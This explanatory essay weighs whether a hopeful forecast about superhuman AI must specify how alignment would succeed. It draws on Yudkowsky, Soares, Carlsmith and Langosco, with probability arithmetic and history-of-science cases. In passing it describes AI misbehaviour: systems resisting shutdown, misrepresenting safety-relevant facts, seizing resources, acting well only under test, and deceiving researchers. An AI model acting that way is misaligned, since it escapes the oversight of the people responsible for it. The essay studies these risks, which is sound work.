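# Must a Hopeful AI Scenario Say How Things Go Right?

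## The dispute, and what "specifying a mechanism" can mean

Alignment is the task of getting an artificial intelligence (AI) system to pursue what its developers or users intend, even when it could do something else without being noticed. The hardest case is a superhuman system, which outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. People cannot reliably check such a system's work. Informed people disagree unusually widely about what would happen if a company built one with present methods. Some think catastrophe is almost certain, while others think it is very unlikely.

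Much of the disagreement is about AI itself, such as how training shapes a system's aims, how fast capabilities will grow, and how careful companies will be. But some of it is about how to reason when a person expects a good outcome and cannot say how it would come about. Some of the most worried writers hold that such an expectation deserves almost no weight. Others think the missing explanation proves little, because people seldom know in advance how they will solve a hard problem.

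### What aligning a superhuman system involves

Developers train an AI system rather than writing its aims into it line by line. A program runs a large network of adjustable numbers on a task, scores the result, and shifts the numbers in whatever direction would have raised the score. After enough repetitions the network does well at the task. The score depends on behaviour, so two different aims that lead to the same behaviour during training get the same score.

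*IABIED Book Review*, which assesses the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an example from 2022. Researchers trained an AI player in the video game CoinRun by rewarding it for reaching a coin, which they always put at the end of the level. When they then moved the coin to random places, the player still ran to the end and rarely picked it up. Placing the coin at random during training teaches the player to go for the coin. The fix is simple in this game partly because anyone can see the mistake on the screen.

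Nobody could count on seeing a problem in a superhuman system. Its output might be a design or a strategy whose effects no human can work out beforehand, and a system that understood its situation could behave well only while people were testing it. *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, makes both points. Its author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley.

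In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines success by first describing failure. In a "loss of control", AI systems resist shutdown, misrepresent facts that matter for safety or take resources without permission, on such a scale that they become the dominant actors on the planet, with humans sidelined or dead. Carlsmith then distinguishes several ways to avert this. People could avoid the problem by never building superhuman agents, handle it by building such agents but using them only for a limited set of tasks or under severe restrictions, or solve it by building them and safely getting their main benefits.

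Carlsmith's standard for solving is deliberately modest. It does not require one technique to work on every later, stronger system, or safety to last forever. If people could safely use the weakest system that counts as superhuman, they could ask it for help with the next one. If it reported that it could not make the next one safe, they would at least know about the problem.

So the kind of success someone hopes for determines what they have to explain. Someone who hopes that governments will prevent superhuman systems for thirty years has to explain the treaties and inspections, but not training methods. Someone who hopes for a solution in Carlsmith's sense does need a technique, though possibly one that works only at the first step. "Mechanism" should cover both cases, so it means a causal account of what would produce the good outcome and why it would work.

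### Who disagrees, and about what

In this report, a pessimist is someone who puts the probability of catastrophe from superhuman AI built with present methods above about 90 percent. The best-known pessimists are Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, who together wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and mean the title literally. The essay *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview* reports that Yudkowsky has put the odds at 99.5 percent and Soares at "above 95 percent", and that Soares considers even the word "risk" too mild. Yudkowsky's pessimism predates the book. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls that on April 1, 2022, ostensibly as a joke, Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", since humanity was not going to solve alignment or even try very hard.

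The pessimists' claim is conditional. It concerns what happens if someone builds a superhuman system with anything like current techniques, and a pessimist may still hope that nobody does. Yudkowsky also thinks alignment is possible in principle, so the dispute is over whether anyone will achieve it in time.

A moderate takes the risk seriously but rejects near-certainty of catastrophe. Moderates range from people who think catastrophe somewhat unlikely to people who think it more likely than not. The label excludes people who see no serious danger. *IABIED Book Review* describes several such groups, including sceptics who doubt that superhuman systems are possible or would be very powerful, and optimists who think alignment is easy. It would be odd to ask a sceptic who expects no superhuman system this century for an alignment technique. The dispute over mechanisms is sharpest between people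 who agree that superhuman systems are coming and that aligning them is hard.

The pessimists demand that anyone with a hopeful view name the technique that would align a superhuman system and explain why it would work. Otherwise, they argue, the view deserves almost no credence (degree of belief, expressed as a probability).

The demand rests on pessimists' belief that alignment is a default-failure task, one that goes wrong unless something specific makes it go right, just as a long computer program usually fails on its first run. They also complain that nobody has supplied what is needed. "There's no plan", Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin*. A supplement on the book's website, *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, calls one prominent proposal so short on specifics that it is hard to criticise, and says the AI companies' plans amount to little more than "a vague aspiration or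 gimmick". Outside MIRI, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post of July 2026, also says that nobody has a plan, and adds that people cannot even picture what AI going well would look like.

Moderates reply that good outcomes in complex systems often come from partial fixes that nobody foresaw. If so, the details would be missing now even if things were going to turn out well, so their absence proves little. Holden Karnofsky, a moderate, sketches a hopeful course of events in *Success without dignity* and concedes that many readers will find it vague and wishful, and that they may be right.

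A milder request resembles the demand but is distinct from it. After OpenAI published its approach to alignment research in 2022, Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares, wrote on their behalf to praise the company for stating a plan, although they disagreed with the plan itself, and to challenge Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same. This request is about conduct, namely that an organisation building something dangerous should write down what it intends so that others can look for flaws. Someone can agree with it entirely and still think that a hope without a written plan deserves a credence of 30 percent.

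### Why near-certainty depends on the demand

*The AI doomers are not making an argument* compares the two sides to the drawing that can be seen as either a rabbit or a duck. It concludes that they hold different worldviews, in which assumptions, ways of reading evidence, methods of prediction and values depend on one another. Leaving values aside, a worldview is a connected set of assumptions about how AI, institutions and people behave, from which forecasts follow. A scenario is one course of events that a worldview allows. In Yudkowsky and Soares's worldview, nearly every scenario with a superhuman system ends in extinction. In the rival worldview the essay describes, AI is "normal technology", comparable to electricity or the internet, and society adapts to it with the help of safety research and sensible regulation.

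A person who is unsure which worldview is right can still arrive at one number, by taking a weighted average. Let *w* be the weight on the benign worldview, *b* the probability of catastrophe if the benign worldview is right, and *d* the probability of catastrophe if the dark one is. Then

P(catastrophe) = *w* × *b* + (1 − *w*) × *d*.

Suppose that catastrophe is certain on the dark worldview (*d* = 100 percent) and has a 10 percent chance on the benign one. With a weight of 20 percent on the benign worldview, the overall probability of catastrophe is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.82, or 82 percent. That is terrifying, but far below 99 percent. Even someone who thinks the pessimists are four times as likely to be right as their opponents would fall short of the 90 percent threshold for being a pessimist.

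Rearranging the same formula gives the largest weight a person can put on the benign worldview and still hold a given overall credence. The table shows this maximum for two versions of the benign worldview, one with a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and a much gloomier one with a 50 percent chance.

| Overall credence in catastrophe | Largest weight if *b* = 10% | Largest weight if *b* = 50% |
|---|---|---|
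| 90% | 11.1% | 20% |
| 95% | 5.6% | 10% |
| 99% | 1.1% | 2% |
| 99.5% | 0.6% | 1% |

These figures favor the pessimist because they treat catastrophe as certain under the dark worldview. If catastrophe is only 98 percent likely under that worldview, no weighting of the two worldviews reaches 99 percent, since an average cannot exceed the larger of its two numbers. A fuller calculation would also include a catch-all, meaning some probability for possibilities that nobody has listed.

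The formula also applies outside AI. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses its general form for risks such as asteroid impacts, to which scientists often assign tiny probabilities. When an expert calculates a probability, the result holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The probability to act on must also include a second part, the chance that the argument is flawed multiplied by the probability of the event if it is. When the calculated probability is extremely small, this second part can easily be larger than the first. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* makes the same point with an election in which a forecaster's model gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. Nobody should be that confident, because the model may be wrong even if no one can point to the error.

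This seems to favor the moderate, who can put weight on "the pessimists' argument contains a mistake" without saying what the mistake is, let alone naming an alignment technique. But Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* grants that some of its analysis is bound to be mistaken, though not necessarily in a hopeful direction. In the formula, the case where the argument fails may still end in catastrophe. Suppose the argument has a 20 percent chance of being flawed. If catastrophe is certain when the argument is sound and 95 percent likely when it is flawed, the overall probability is 99 percent. The pessimist can therefore reach near-certainty either by giving benign worldviews almost no weight or by holding that most ways of being wrong about the details still end badly.

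*IABIED Book Review* offers an analogy for the second route. A person who buys a lottery ticket can be almost certain of losing without knowing which number will come up. The example is sound, but the buyer is confident because they know that it is a lottery and roughly how many tickets there are. Part of the dispute is whether aligning an AI resembles drawing a winning ticket, so the weights should reflect that doubt.

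Anyone who is nearly certain of disaster therefore needs a reason to disregard benign worldviews, and the reason offered is that "they are not models." The argument is that an average should cover only rival accounts of how the world works. The pessimists have such an account, which explains how training produces aims that nobody intended and why those aims lead to disaster. On this view, a hopeful person who says that somebody will probably think of something has only described a mood, which doesn't belong in the calculation. If the benign worldview is removed, its 20 percent goes back to the dark worldview, and the total rises from 82 percent to 100.

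This step therefore matters a great deal. Whether it is legitimate depends on what a view must contain to count as a model, and "specify a mechanism" can mean anything from a single sentence to a detailed set of contingency plans.

### Five degrees of specificity

The literature on the dispute has no agreed scale for how fully a scenario specifies a mechanism. The five-degree scale below is new, and the quoted lines are invented examples.

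1. *Bare possibility.* Nothing known rules the good outcome out. "No law of nature forbids a superhuman system that does what its owners intend."
2. *Track record.* People have usually coped with problems of a similar kind. "Early steam boilers exploded all the time and later ones hardly ever did, so AI will probably go the same way."
3. *Search process.* The view says who would find the fix, from what feedback and in what time. "Four hundred researchers with full access to each new model will have six years of small, visible failures to learn from before any system becomes superhuman."
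4. *Named technique.* The view names a method and gives a reason why it should still work on superhuman systems. "A tool that reads a system's plans from its internal activity will expose deception, and it will go on doing so because training never rewards a system for hiding from the tool."
5. *End-to-end plan.* The view covers every stage from the present to safety and examines where each could fail. "Governments will cap the size of training runs for eight years while laboratories build the reading tool and test it on deceptions that outsiders have planted; the likeliest failure is that one government cheats, in which case the others will cut off its supply of chips."

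Showing only that a good outcome is possible adds almost nothing to this dispute, because Yudkowsky grants that it is. A track record is more useful because it can support a numerical estimate, but it doesn't identify a cause. The boiler example leaves open what made boilers safer and whether anything similar is available for AI. Much of the case for AI as normal technology relies on this kind of evidence, citing earlier inventions to which society adapted.

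The search process is the degree of specification that people most often overlook, perhaps because it resembles the degrees next to it. It is a causal account of discovery, which explains why a fix is likely to turn up without saying what the fix is. For example, a company that funds thirty drug trials for a disease can explain how it expects to find a treatment, but not which compound will work. "Someone will figure it out" doesn't describe a search process, because it includes no searchers, feedback or deadline and claims only that a fix is possible.

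Several AI companies plan to have AI systems do much of the alignment research, a strategy that belongs here too, though it can sound like a technique. *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* objects that a company with this strategy has in effect admitted that it cannot solve the problem, whose difficulty nobody knows. It says the company is instead relying on slightly superhuman AI to solve it, which has never been done before. That is a fair description of what the strategy leaves out. As a search process, however, the strategy has definite parts that critics can challenge one at a time. The If Anyone Builds It supplement challenges the feedback, arguing that an AI able to solve alignment would also be able to deceive, and that researchers could not tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, or honest solutions from traps.

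There may also be few people looking for a solution. *PSA*, a 2026 post about who does what in AI safety, says that most people in the field do not work on making superhuman systems share human values or follow instructions. Its rough list of those who do consists of one research centre, probably a second, newly announced group, parts of Google DeepMind, and scattered individuals. The rest evaluate what current models can do, work on policy, or study how to keep an AI from causing harm whether or not it is aligned. Some of that work could contribute to a solution, and the list is presented as incomplete. But anyone who hopes that a large research community will find the answer should first check how many of its members are looking for it.

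Proposals often combine degrees of specificity. On Carlsmith's account, people need a technique for the first superhuman system, which then helps search for whatever its successors require. This combines a named technique for the first step with a search process for all the later ones. A critic who wants a single method that will work at every level of capability wants more than Carlsmith thinks necessary.

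End-to-end plans are rare, but they exist. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, comes close to being one. It is a long, step-by-step scenario in which decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superhuman AI from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarized the prescription as slowing everything down so that the world is ready when such systems arrive. Much of the mechanism during that decade is therefore political. Although this is the most specific hopeful account of the year, the project presents it as "a recommendation, not a prediction", plausible enough to aim for. A scenario's place on this scale should therefore not be read as a probability.

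In the strict form of their demand, pessimists ask for at least a named technique. Moderates usually reply with a track record and, in more careful versions, a search process. This mismatch explains some of the frustration on both sides. More historical examples will never amount to a technique, and showing that no technique exists does not refute a claim about how people find techniques.

### Vague, uncertain, unspecified

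Critics of hopeful views tend to use "vague" for several different faults. Strictly, a claim is vague when people could not agree on what would make it true, and uncertain when its meaning is clear but its truth is unknown. "This coin will land heads" is precise but uncertain. "AI will turn out broadly fine" is vague, even if the speaker is 95 percent confident of it. Making the claim specific fixes the vagueness, for instance by saying that in 2045 humans will still be able to shut down any AI system they choose. This does not reduce the uncertainty or supply a mechanism, because the new claim describes an outcome and not its causes.

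A mechanism is unspecified if nobody has stated it, and unspecifiable if nobody could state it yet. An architect who has drawn no fire exits has left them unspecified, and the owner is right to be alarmed, because architects know how to draw fire exits. Someone who bets on a chess champion against an amateur cannot specify the winning moves, but the bet is still a good one because it rests on evidence about the player. Silence about a mechanism counts against a hope to the extent that a well-informed person should have been able to state the mechanism by now. Whether someone should have been able to do so for alignment is disputed, and the answer may differ from part to part. For example, a laboratory cannot describe a discovery before making it, but it can describe its tests, its staffing, and the result that would make it stop.

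A story describes how events could unfold, whereas a model, in the sense that matters here, rules out some observations. A detailed four-hundred-page novel about a happy future with friendly machines could rule out nothing. Even a one-sentence claim can rule out a great deal, such as the claim that tools for detecting deception will improve at least as fast as the systems they inspect. If that is true, the share of planted deceptions that the tools catch should not fall from one generation of AI to the next. Anyone can test this, and a few bad results in a row would refute the claim.

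By this measure a hopeful view can lack a technique and still be a model. The invented search process above, with its four hundred researchers and six years of visible failures, qualifies because it would be undermined if the failures stopped being visible or if systems became superhuman in two years. "Somebody will think of something" makes no predictions that could be tested this way, so it is accurate to say that this version of hope is not a model. But rejecting a view that predicts nothing does not settle how to divide its probability between the dark worldview and the catch-all. The total reaches 99 percent only if nearly all of that probability goes to the dark worldview or the catch-all is almost as dark.

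## The argument that a hope without a mechanism earns no credence

Pessimists argue that the probability of a vague hope should be assigned to catastrophe instead. They start with a complaint about plans and conclude that, in a task like alignment, not knowing how things will go is itself a reason to expect them to go badly.

### What the pessimists find missing

In item 42 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with the full range of human mental abilities), Yudkowsky argues that worlds which survive have a written plan for surviving, which they do not keep secret and have had for decades by now. He says every candidate plan in our world has gaping holes that he can point out at once. In item 43, he adds that researchers in a surviving world look for flaws in their own proposals, half of the people who would have gone into string theory work on alignment instead,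 and anyone who warns of a lethal problem hears either a proposed solution or a reason why the problem will not arise. He thinks many such worlds die anyway, so he treats a plan as nearly necessary for survival but far from sufficient.

On this view, the lack of a plan also suggests that a civilisation does not take the problem seriously. How strong this evidence is depends on how often surviving worlds would also lack a plan at this stage. Suppose a person starts at even odds of survival and thinks that 90 percent of doomed worlds would have no plan by now. If only 5 percent of surviving worlds would have none, the absence of a plan cuts the chance of survival from 50 percent to about 5. If 60 percent of surviving worlds would have none, the chance falls only to 40 percent. Yudkowsky's item implies something like the first figure, but he supports it by describing how competent people would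 behave and counts no cases.

He would accept any strategy that gave a powerful, useful system a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thinks the answer may be simple. If we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, he writes, we could probably build an aligned superhuman system in six months. He compares this to the history of neural networks. Most networks used to pass their signals through a fragile S-shaped function called a sigmoid. A far simpler function, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged, works much better, but researchers took decades to find and adopt it. With this comparison, he concedes to the moderates that a working technique may exist even though nobody today could name it.

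The request that AI companies publish their plans is similarly modest. Rob Bensinger says a company's plan may branch wherever the company expects to learn something important later, and may be vague about details too sensitive to publish, but he wants it to be more concrete than a promise to be conscientious once the developers have the system in front of them.

Researchers have made proposals. Soares, in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, goes through more than ten and asks whether each one addresses the step he considers hardest. He expects that a system's abilities will at some point work far outside the conditions of its training, where the good behaviour that training produced will not persist. He compares this to human evolution, in which natural selection shaped people to reproduce, but they invented birth control once they became clever enough.

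Soares examines a proposal to train AI systems to be truthful and then ask them whether they are plotting anything. He replies that truthfulness is an attractive property, but the proposal doesn't explain how to instill or preserve it. He says nobody knows how to make a very capable system reliably pursue even a goal as simple as making diamonds, and "truth" is much harder to define than carbon atoms in a lattice. Another proposal would train a second system to read out what the first one knows, so that it can report deception as it begins. Soares expects the second system to fail just when the first starts to think in new concepts, much as a brain scanner developed on early mammals would be of little use on a primate doing topology. If the second system does keep up, it has become powerful too, and someone must then keep it honest. Soares grants that the problem may turn out to be easy,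 but says that pointing this out does not solve it.

Soares wrote most of these exchanges as dialogues with imaginary versions of real researchers, and he warns that he has probably misunderstood some of their views. The dialogues are therefore better evidence of what he would accept than of what his colleagues think. They also show that even a hundred-page proposal wouldn't satisfy him if it simply assumed the one step he doubts.

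Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book applies the same test to the companies. Elon Musk plans for his company, xAI, to build an AI that seeks the truth. The book's supplement, If Anyone Builds It, objects that training a system to seek truth does not make it care about truth, and that a superhuman system that did care about truth above all else would have little use for humans, who are an inefficient way to produce it. It cites xAI's chatbot, Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" after the company instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. The incident is fair evidence that developers cannot set a system's character at will, but much weaker evidence about what a superhuman system would want.

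One objection is that a company might have a better plan that it keeps secret. The supplement responds with an example about passwords. In 2017 the man who wrote the official American guidelines recommending short passwords full of odd symbols apologised for them, and the standards agency withdrew them. Eight years later many banks still required such passwords. Organisations often employ experts and fail to use what they know, so an outsider should not assume that a weak public plan conceals a strong private one. This argument does not, however, rule out a secret plan.

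### The argument in four steps

No single text sets out the whole argument. Assembled from these writings, it runs as follows.

1. A view earns credence by constraining what we expect to observe.
2. A hopeful view that names no technique constrains nothing.
3. Alignment is a default-failure task.
4. Ignorance about the details therefore favours failure.

The claims about expectation are meant to remove the hopeful view from the weighted average of worldviews, and the claims about failure are meant to show where that view's probability should go. A moderate can resist the conclusion by accepting that "somebody will think of something" is not a model but denying that ignorance points towards catastrophe, or by granting that alignment fails by default but denying that a hope without a technique is empty.

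### Believing before knowing how

The demand that a view constrain expectations comes from Yudkowsky's *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*, an older essay about science in general. He describes a hypothesis as something that controls a person's anticipations, and he argues that a theory that fits every possible result is a disguised form of ignorance. He borrows Carl Sagan's example of a man who says there is an invisible dragon in his garage. When visitors propose to measure its breath, look for footprints or throw flour over it, the man always has an excuse ready for why they will find nothing. He says he believes in the dragon but expects the same results as a sceptic. Yudkowsky's historical example is phlogiston, the substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought escaped from burning things. They could always use it to explain a result afterwards but never to predict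 one.

"Somebody will solve it" can end a conversation in the same way. The demand for a mechanism seems right as far as it goes, but a view can constrain expectations without naming one, and Yudkowsky's own essay has a good example. When Darwin and Wallace proposed natural selection, the theory made no quantitative predictions, mostly explained facts people already knew, and lacked an underlying mechanism, because nobody knew about DNA. It also conflicted with the best physics of the day. Physicists had calculated that the Sun could not have burned for more than about 40 million years, and Lord Kelvin thought this disproved evolution by natural selection, which seemed to need hundreds of millions. The biologists were right. The physicists' calculation was exact but left out nuclear reactions, which nobody had discovered yet.

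Yudkowsky himself concludes that people should not reject a theory merely because it is vague, if it does better than the available alternatives. Darwin knew one mechanism, selection, but not the one beneath it, inheritance. Mechanisms come in layers like this, so anyone who demands one has to say which layer they mean.

Medicine has clearer cases. Howick (2011) points out in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning* that people used aspirin for a century before anyone identified how it relieves pain. When he wrote, researchers still did not fully understand general anaesthesia, and doctors were suppressing the tremors of Parkinson's disease by stimulating the brain with electrodes without knowing why it helped. They relied on comparative studies, which test whether patients who receive a treatment do better than those who do not, without examining what happens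 inside the body.

Some philosophers think this should not be enough. In 2007 Federica Russo and Jon Williamson defended what is now called the Russo–Williamson thesis. Wilde (2022), in *A Dilemma for the Russo–Williamson Thesis*, gives a recent version, which says that to establish a causal claim in medicine, one normally has to establish both a suitable correlation and a mechanism that accounts for it. One argument for the thesis is that correlations also arise from chance, bias, and hidden factors that affect both the supposed cause and effect, and knowing the mechanism helps to exclude these. Another is that doctors use causal claims to explain illness as well as to predict it, and Russo and Williamson hold that explaining it requires identifying a mechanism.

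The best-known objection comes from the case of smoking. In 1962 the Royal College of Physicians concluded that cigarettes cause lung cancer and suggested public education and limits on smoking in public places, though nobody had yet established how smoke produces tumours. Wilde finds it implausible that the College had not yet established its claim, since its proposals would then have been inappropriate. The philosopher Donald Gillies responds by weakening the thesis to require only a plausible mechanism. Many moderates would happily accept that weaker condition for alignment, since even Yudkowsky thinks a solution exists.

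A known mechanism can also mislead. Howick's main example is hormone replacement therapy. One study followed 2,656 women who took oestrogen and 3,437 who did not for ten years or more, and found that the users had lower mortality from every cause except cancer. Researchers also expected oestrogen to protect the heart because it lowers fats in the blood, widens the vessels and makes clots less likely. Doctors prescribed the therapy widely, but in 2002 a randomised trial suggested that women taking the hormones were more likely to die of heart disease and stroke. The earlier data had already given reason for doubt, because the women who did not take hormones were also more likely to be murdered. Since hormones don't prevent murder, the two groups must have differed from the start. Some researchers now think the therapy helps women in their fifties and harms older ones, though others doubt it.

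So naming an alignment technique and explaining why it ought to work does not justify much confidence. The oestrogen story was more detailed than any account of how to align a superhuman system, and doctors could check parts of it in the laboratory.

Williamson replied that Howick had misread him, since the thesis requires evidence *that* a mechanism exists, and a good trial might supply it. Howick answered that this is circular unless the evidence for the mechanism is independent of the effect that the mechanism is supposed to explain. Whoever is right, the thesis gives the pessimists limited support, because it concerns when a claim counts as established, which for Williamson means that people may use it as evidence for further claims. No moderate says that a good outcome from superhuman AI is established. The efficacy of a drug with an unknown mechanism, halfway through its first trial,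 is not established either, but nobody concludes that its chance of working is close to zero.

Geology seems to offer an opposing case, in which scientists withheld belief until they had a mechanism. Early in the twentieth century, the meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that continents move, which would explain why fossils and rock formations match across oceans. The theory remained out of favour for decades. Pellegrini (2019) quotes a typical explanation, that scientists struggled to test the idea with the technology of the time and lacked a convincing mechanism. Times Higher Education's *The shifting fortunes of drift* calls the missing mechanism the standard textbook answer.

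That answer is false, according to the historian Naomi Oreskes in *Continental Drift*. Geologists in the 1920s and early 1930s debated several mechanisms. Reginald Daly of Harvard suggested that continents slide downhill over a glassy layer. The Irish geologist John Joly thought that heat from radioactivity periodically melts the rock beneath them. In Britain, Arthur Holmes proposed that the same heat drives slow currents in the mantle, which rise at the mid-ocean ridges, carry the continents along, and sink at the deep trenches. Geologists read and cited Holmes widely, and many thought he had found the cause. Geologists now generally accept mantle convection as the cause of plate movements.

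Americans rejected the theory anyway. In *The Rejection of Continental Drift*, Oreskes (1999) argues from extensive archival research that it seemed to violate their standards of scientific practice. They believed in weighing several hypotheses side by side and thought Wegener had picked a theory first and looked for evidence afterwards. Drift also contradicted the model of a floating crust, which they had used successfully in calculations, and threatened their practice of using the present to interpret the past. In 1933 many of them accepted an alternative, vanished land bridges, though the only evidence for the bridges was the fossils they were supposed to explain. Opinion shifted when physicists studying magnetism in old rocks found signs that the continents had moved. By 1966 researchers had confirmed a further prediction, that the sea floor would carry parallel stripes of alternating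 magnetism.

A defender of the textbook account can reply that the measurements that vindicated Holmes came decades later, so geologists still lacked a *convincing* mechanism. That is reasonable, but it changes the lesson, because an essentially correct mechanism already in print did little to persuade the sceptics, while new observations convinced them within about a decade.

In all these cases, people who did not know the mechanism had evidence of the outcome. Patients' pain went away, smokers died, and the continents left matching fossils. This limits how much the cases help moderates, because nobody has built a superhuman system and seen what happened. The history of science therefore refutes the rule that no one may believe without a mechanism, but not the narrower rule that someone with neither a mechanism nor any record of the outcome needs some other kind of support.

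### What a search has to offer

A search process is the obvious candidate for that support. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, bases its optimism on such a process, even though it says the field is not on track and cites an estimate of 300 full-time technical safety researchers. It argues that alignment is a machine-learning problem on which people can do real science as models become more advanced.

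This hope names no technique, but it does imply that what researchers learn by experimenting on one generation of models should help them with the next. If those lessons repeatedly failed to carry over, that would count heavily against it. Soares expects researchers to see little more advance evidence of the central difficulty than they have already. The two views agree about some observations, though. Soares complains that people wait for language models to have special trouble answering ethical questions, as if his view predicted it, when it doesn't. If a moderate cites well-behaved chatbots as a success for the search, that doesn't favor the moderate's view over Soares's, because both sides expected chatbots to behave well.

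Soares himself would give credence to a search under the right conditions. He thinks the study of "natural abstractions" is one of the few agendas that aim at the real problem. It starts from the guess that very different minds will arrive at similar concepts. If that is right, people might be able to identify the concepts inside an alien mind and direct the mind at one of them. Soares doubts the guess and does not expect the agenda to succeed. But he says that if two hundred people were pursuing about a hundred largely uncorrelated agendas of this quality, he would start to think the odds were favourable.

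For example, suppose each agenda has a 1 percent chance of success, independent of the others. With three agendas, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 3 percent. With a hundred, it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent, even though it would be right to expect any single agenda to fail. These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on independence. If all hundred agendas relied on one assumption with a 10 percent chance of being true, the total could not exceed 10 percent, however many more like them were added. Soares also says that natural abstractions would solve a big part of the problem, not all of it, so one success might not be enough.

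Even so, the concession is hard to reconcile with the claim that a hope must name its technique to earn any credence. In Soares's imagined field, nobody could say which agenda would work, and the number and variety of serious attempts make the difference. His other writing fits this reading. *A central AI alignment problem* attributes his pessimism to the tiny number of people working on what he sees as the core of alignment, rather than to extraordinary technical difficulty. Elsewhere he predicts "death by problem not assailed". If neglect is the main problem, evidence about who is working on what should change his credence, even if nobody can name a technique.

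*AGI Ruin* contains a better objection to relying on a search. It argues in item 38 that the field of AI safety cannot recognise real progress, so a billion dollars of new funding would produce mostly noise. Searching for a drug works because trials show which compound is effective. Without a comparable test, a hundred alignment agendas might all be declared successes. The 63 percent above is the chance that somebody finds a solution. If people then have only an even chance of picking it out from the others, the chance of success drops to about 32 percent, and the wrong choice could be fatal. A moderate who relies on a search should therefore be able to describe how the searchers would know they had succeeded, though this demands less than naming the technique in advance.

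### Which way ignorance points

Much of the debate between pessimists and moderates follows an exchange that Langosco, an AI safety researcher, describes in *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well*. Alice says the probability of catastrophe is high because every plausible scenario she knows of ends in it. Bob replies that she is overconfident, because people are bad at predicting new technology, and that she should lower her estimate to account for that. Langosco has heard this conversation with Bob's estimate at 0.5 percent and Alice's at 10 percent, and also with Bob's at 10 percent and Alice's at 90 percent.

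Langosco thinks they disagree about what happens by default, not about how predictable the future is. Modern aviation is a default-success task, because decades of engineering have made accidents rare and a crash usually requires several independent failures at once. New software fails by default, since fixing one bug usually just exposes the next. Langosco says failure is the default when people do something for the first time and when a capable adversary is trying to break what they have built, and that both conditions apply to advanced AI.

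An analogy supports the claim about ignorance. Suppose the engineer in charge of a company's software security thinks the system is almost certainly insecure, and a colleague says, "You don't completely understand it, so you might be wrong." The engineer may well be wrong, but that is no comfort, because attackers exploit whatever the defenders have misunderstood, so the defenders' ignorance makes a break-in more likely. The analogy depends on there being attackers, and the two sides dispute, among other things, whether a superhuman system would probe for its developers' mistakes as an attacker would.

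Langosco also asks why Bob's general humility should stop at any particular number. If people's poor record of prediction means that Alice may not say 90 percent, why may she say 30, when the risk of extinction from an ordinary new technology is close to zero? Anyone at 30 percent already trusts an argument about AI in particular, and Langosco thinks that reaching 90 takes little more trust. Comparing the odds suggests that it takes much more. Someone who starts at 0.1 percent, which Langosco considers a reasonable first reaction, needs evidence that multiplies the odds by about 110 to reach 10 percent, and then by another 81 to reach 90, so the second step takes nearly as much evidence as the first. But Bob can't say where his argument stops, so it doesn't show that 90 percent is too high.

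Within one view, some uncertainties can also worsen the outlook while others improve it. Langosco is unsure what the first AI to surpass human scientists will be like, which makes the outlook worse because any safety strategy that assumes a particular kind of system will probably fail. Langosco also doubts that governments will delay large training runs by more than ten years but does not rule it out, which makes the outlook better than if such a delay were impossible.

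A pessimist might estimate the probability of extinction as follows. Nearly every concrete scenario they can imagine ends in extinction, so the probability within their model is 99 percent. The model is certainly wrong somewhere. Technical surprises would mostly make things worse, since a safety researcher who has misjudged what the first superhuman systems look like is badly placed to make them safe. But other surprises could help. Regulation might give researchers ten more years, faster progress in understanding the insides of AI systems might produce convincing demonstrations of danger, and the wider scientific community might respond with more care. That story is unlikely, because it needs many things to go better than expected, but there are many stories like it, and together they might have a probability of 10 percent. *AGI Ruin* calls such a favorable surprise a "positive model violation".

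If each of these good surprises prevents catastrophe, the overall probability of catastrophe is 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89 percent, which Langosco rounds to 90. If they prevent it only half the time, the probability is 94 percent. Langosco calls the adjustment "sketchy", says it could reasonably be larger or smaller, and does not personally put catastrophe above 90 percent.

In the sketch, alignment still fails by default and most surprises are still bad, but survival is ten times as probable as in the original model. Almost all of that probability comes from stories that contain no alignment technique, only a rough account of which events might help and why. So even if alignment fails by default, a hope of this kind earns perhaps 10 percent credence. Langosco similarly advises Bob to stop appealing to uncertainty in general and offer concrete reasons, for instance that governments could hold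 off advanced AI for forty years while researchers solve the problem.

Readers of the post challenged its starting premise. One commenter wrote that nobody can arrive at "default failure" without a model, and that people dispute the model used here, in which an accident produces a superhuman system with a more or less random goal. The reply, evidently Langosco's, agreed that default failure needs supporting reasons and said the post had not tried to give them. Another comment compared the situation to worrying about an enormous bomb made from a hypothetical chemical, where people doubt that anyone can make the chemical, or that it would react at all, more than they doubt that someone could defuse the bomb. The argument is weaker than it looks because "ignorance favours failure" follows only for someone who already accepts that alignment fails by default. How hard alignment is was the first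 of three questions that Kraus's Lawfare review found Yudkowsky and Soares had left open.

Bensinger's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) supplies some of the missing support. He argues that complex software goes wrong in dozens of unexpected ways, and that reliable versions of a program almost always arrive long after unreliable ones. He concludes that people should start out pessimistic about any new software on which lives depend, and be more pessimistic when competitors are racing to finish first. This evidence comes from a broad class of projects and does not rest on any theory of superhuman minds. Bensinger also admits that a project can succeed even when many things must go right, since NASA usually launches its rockets successfully. But NASA, like the aviation industry, had years of explosions and crashes to learn from. People can learn to succeed reliably at tasks they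 used to fail at, and the disagreement about alignment is partly about whether they will get enough practice before a mistake becomes irreversible.

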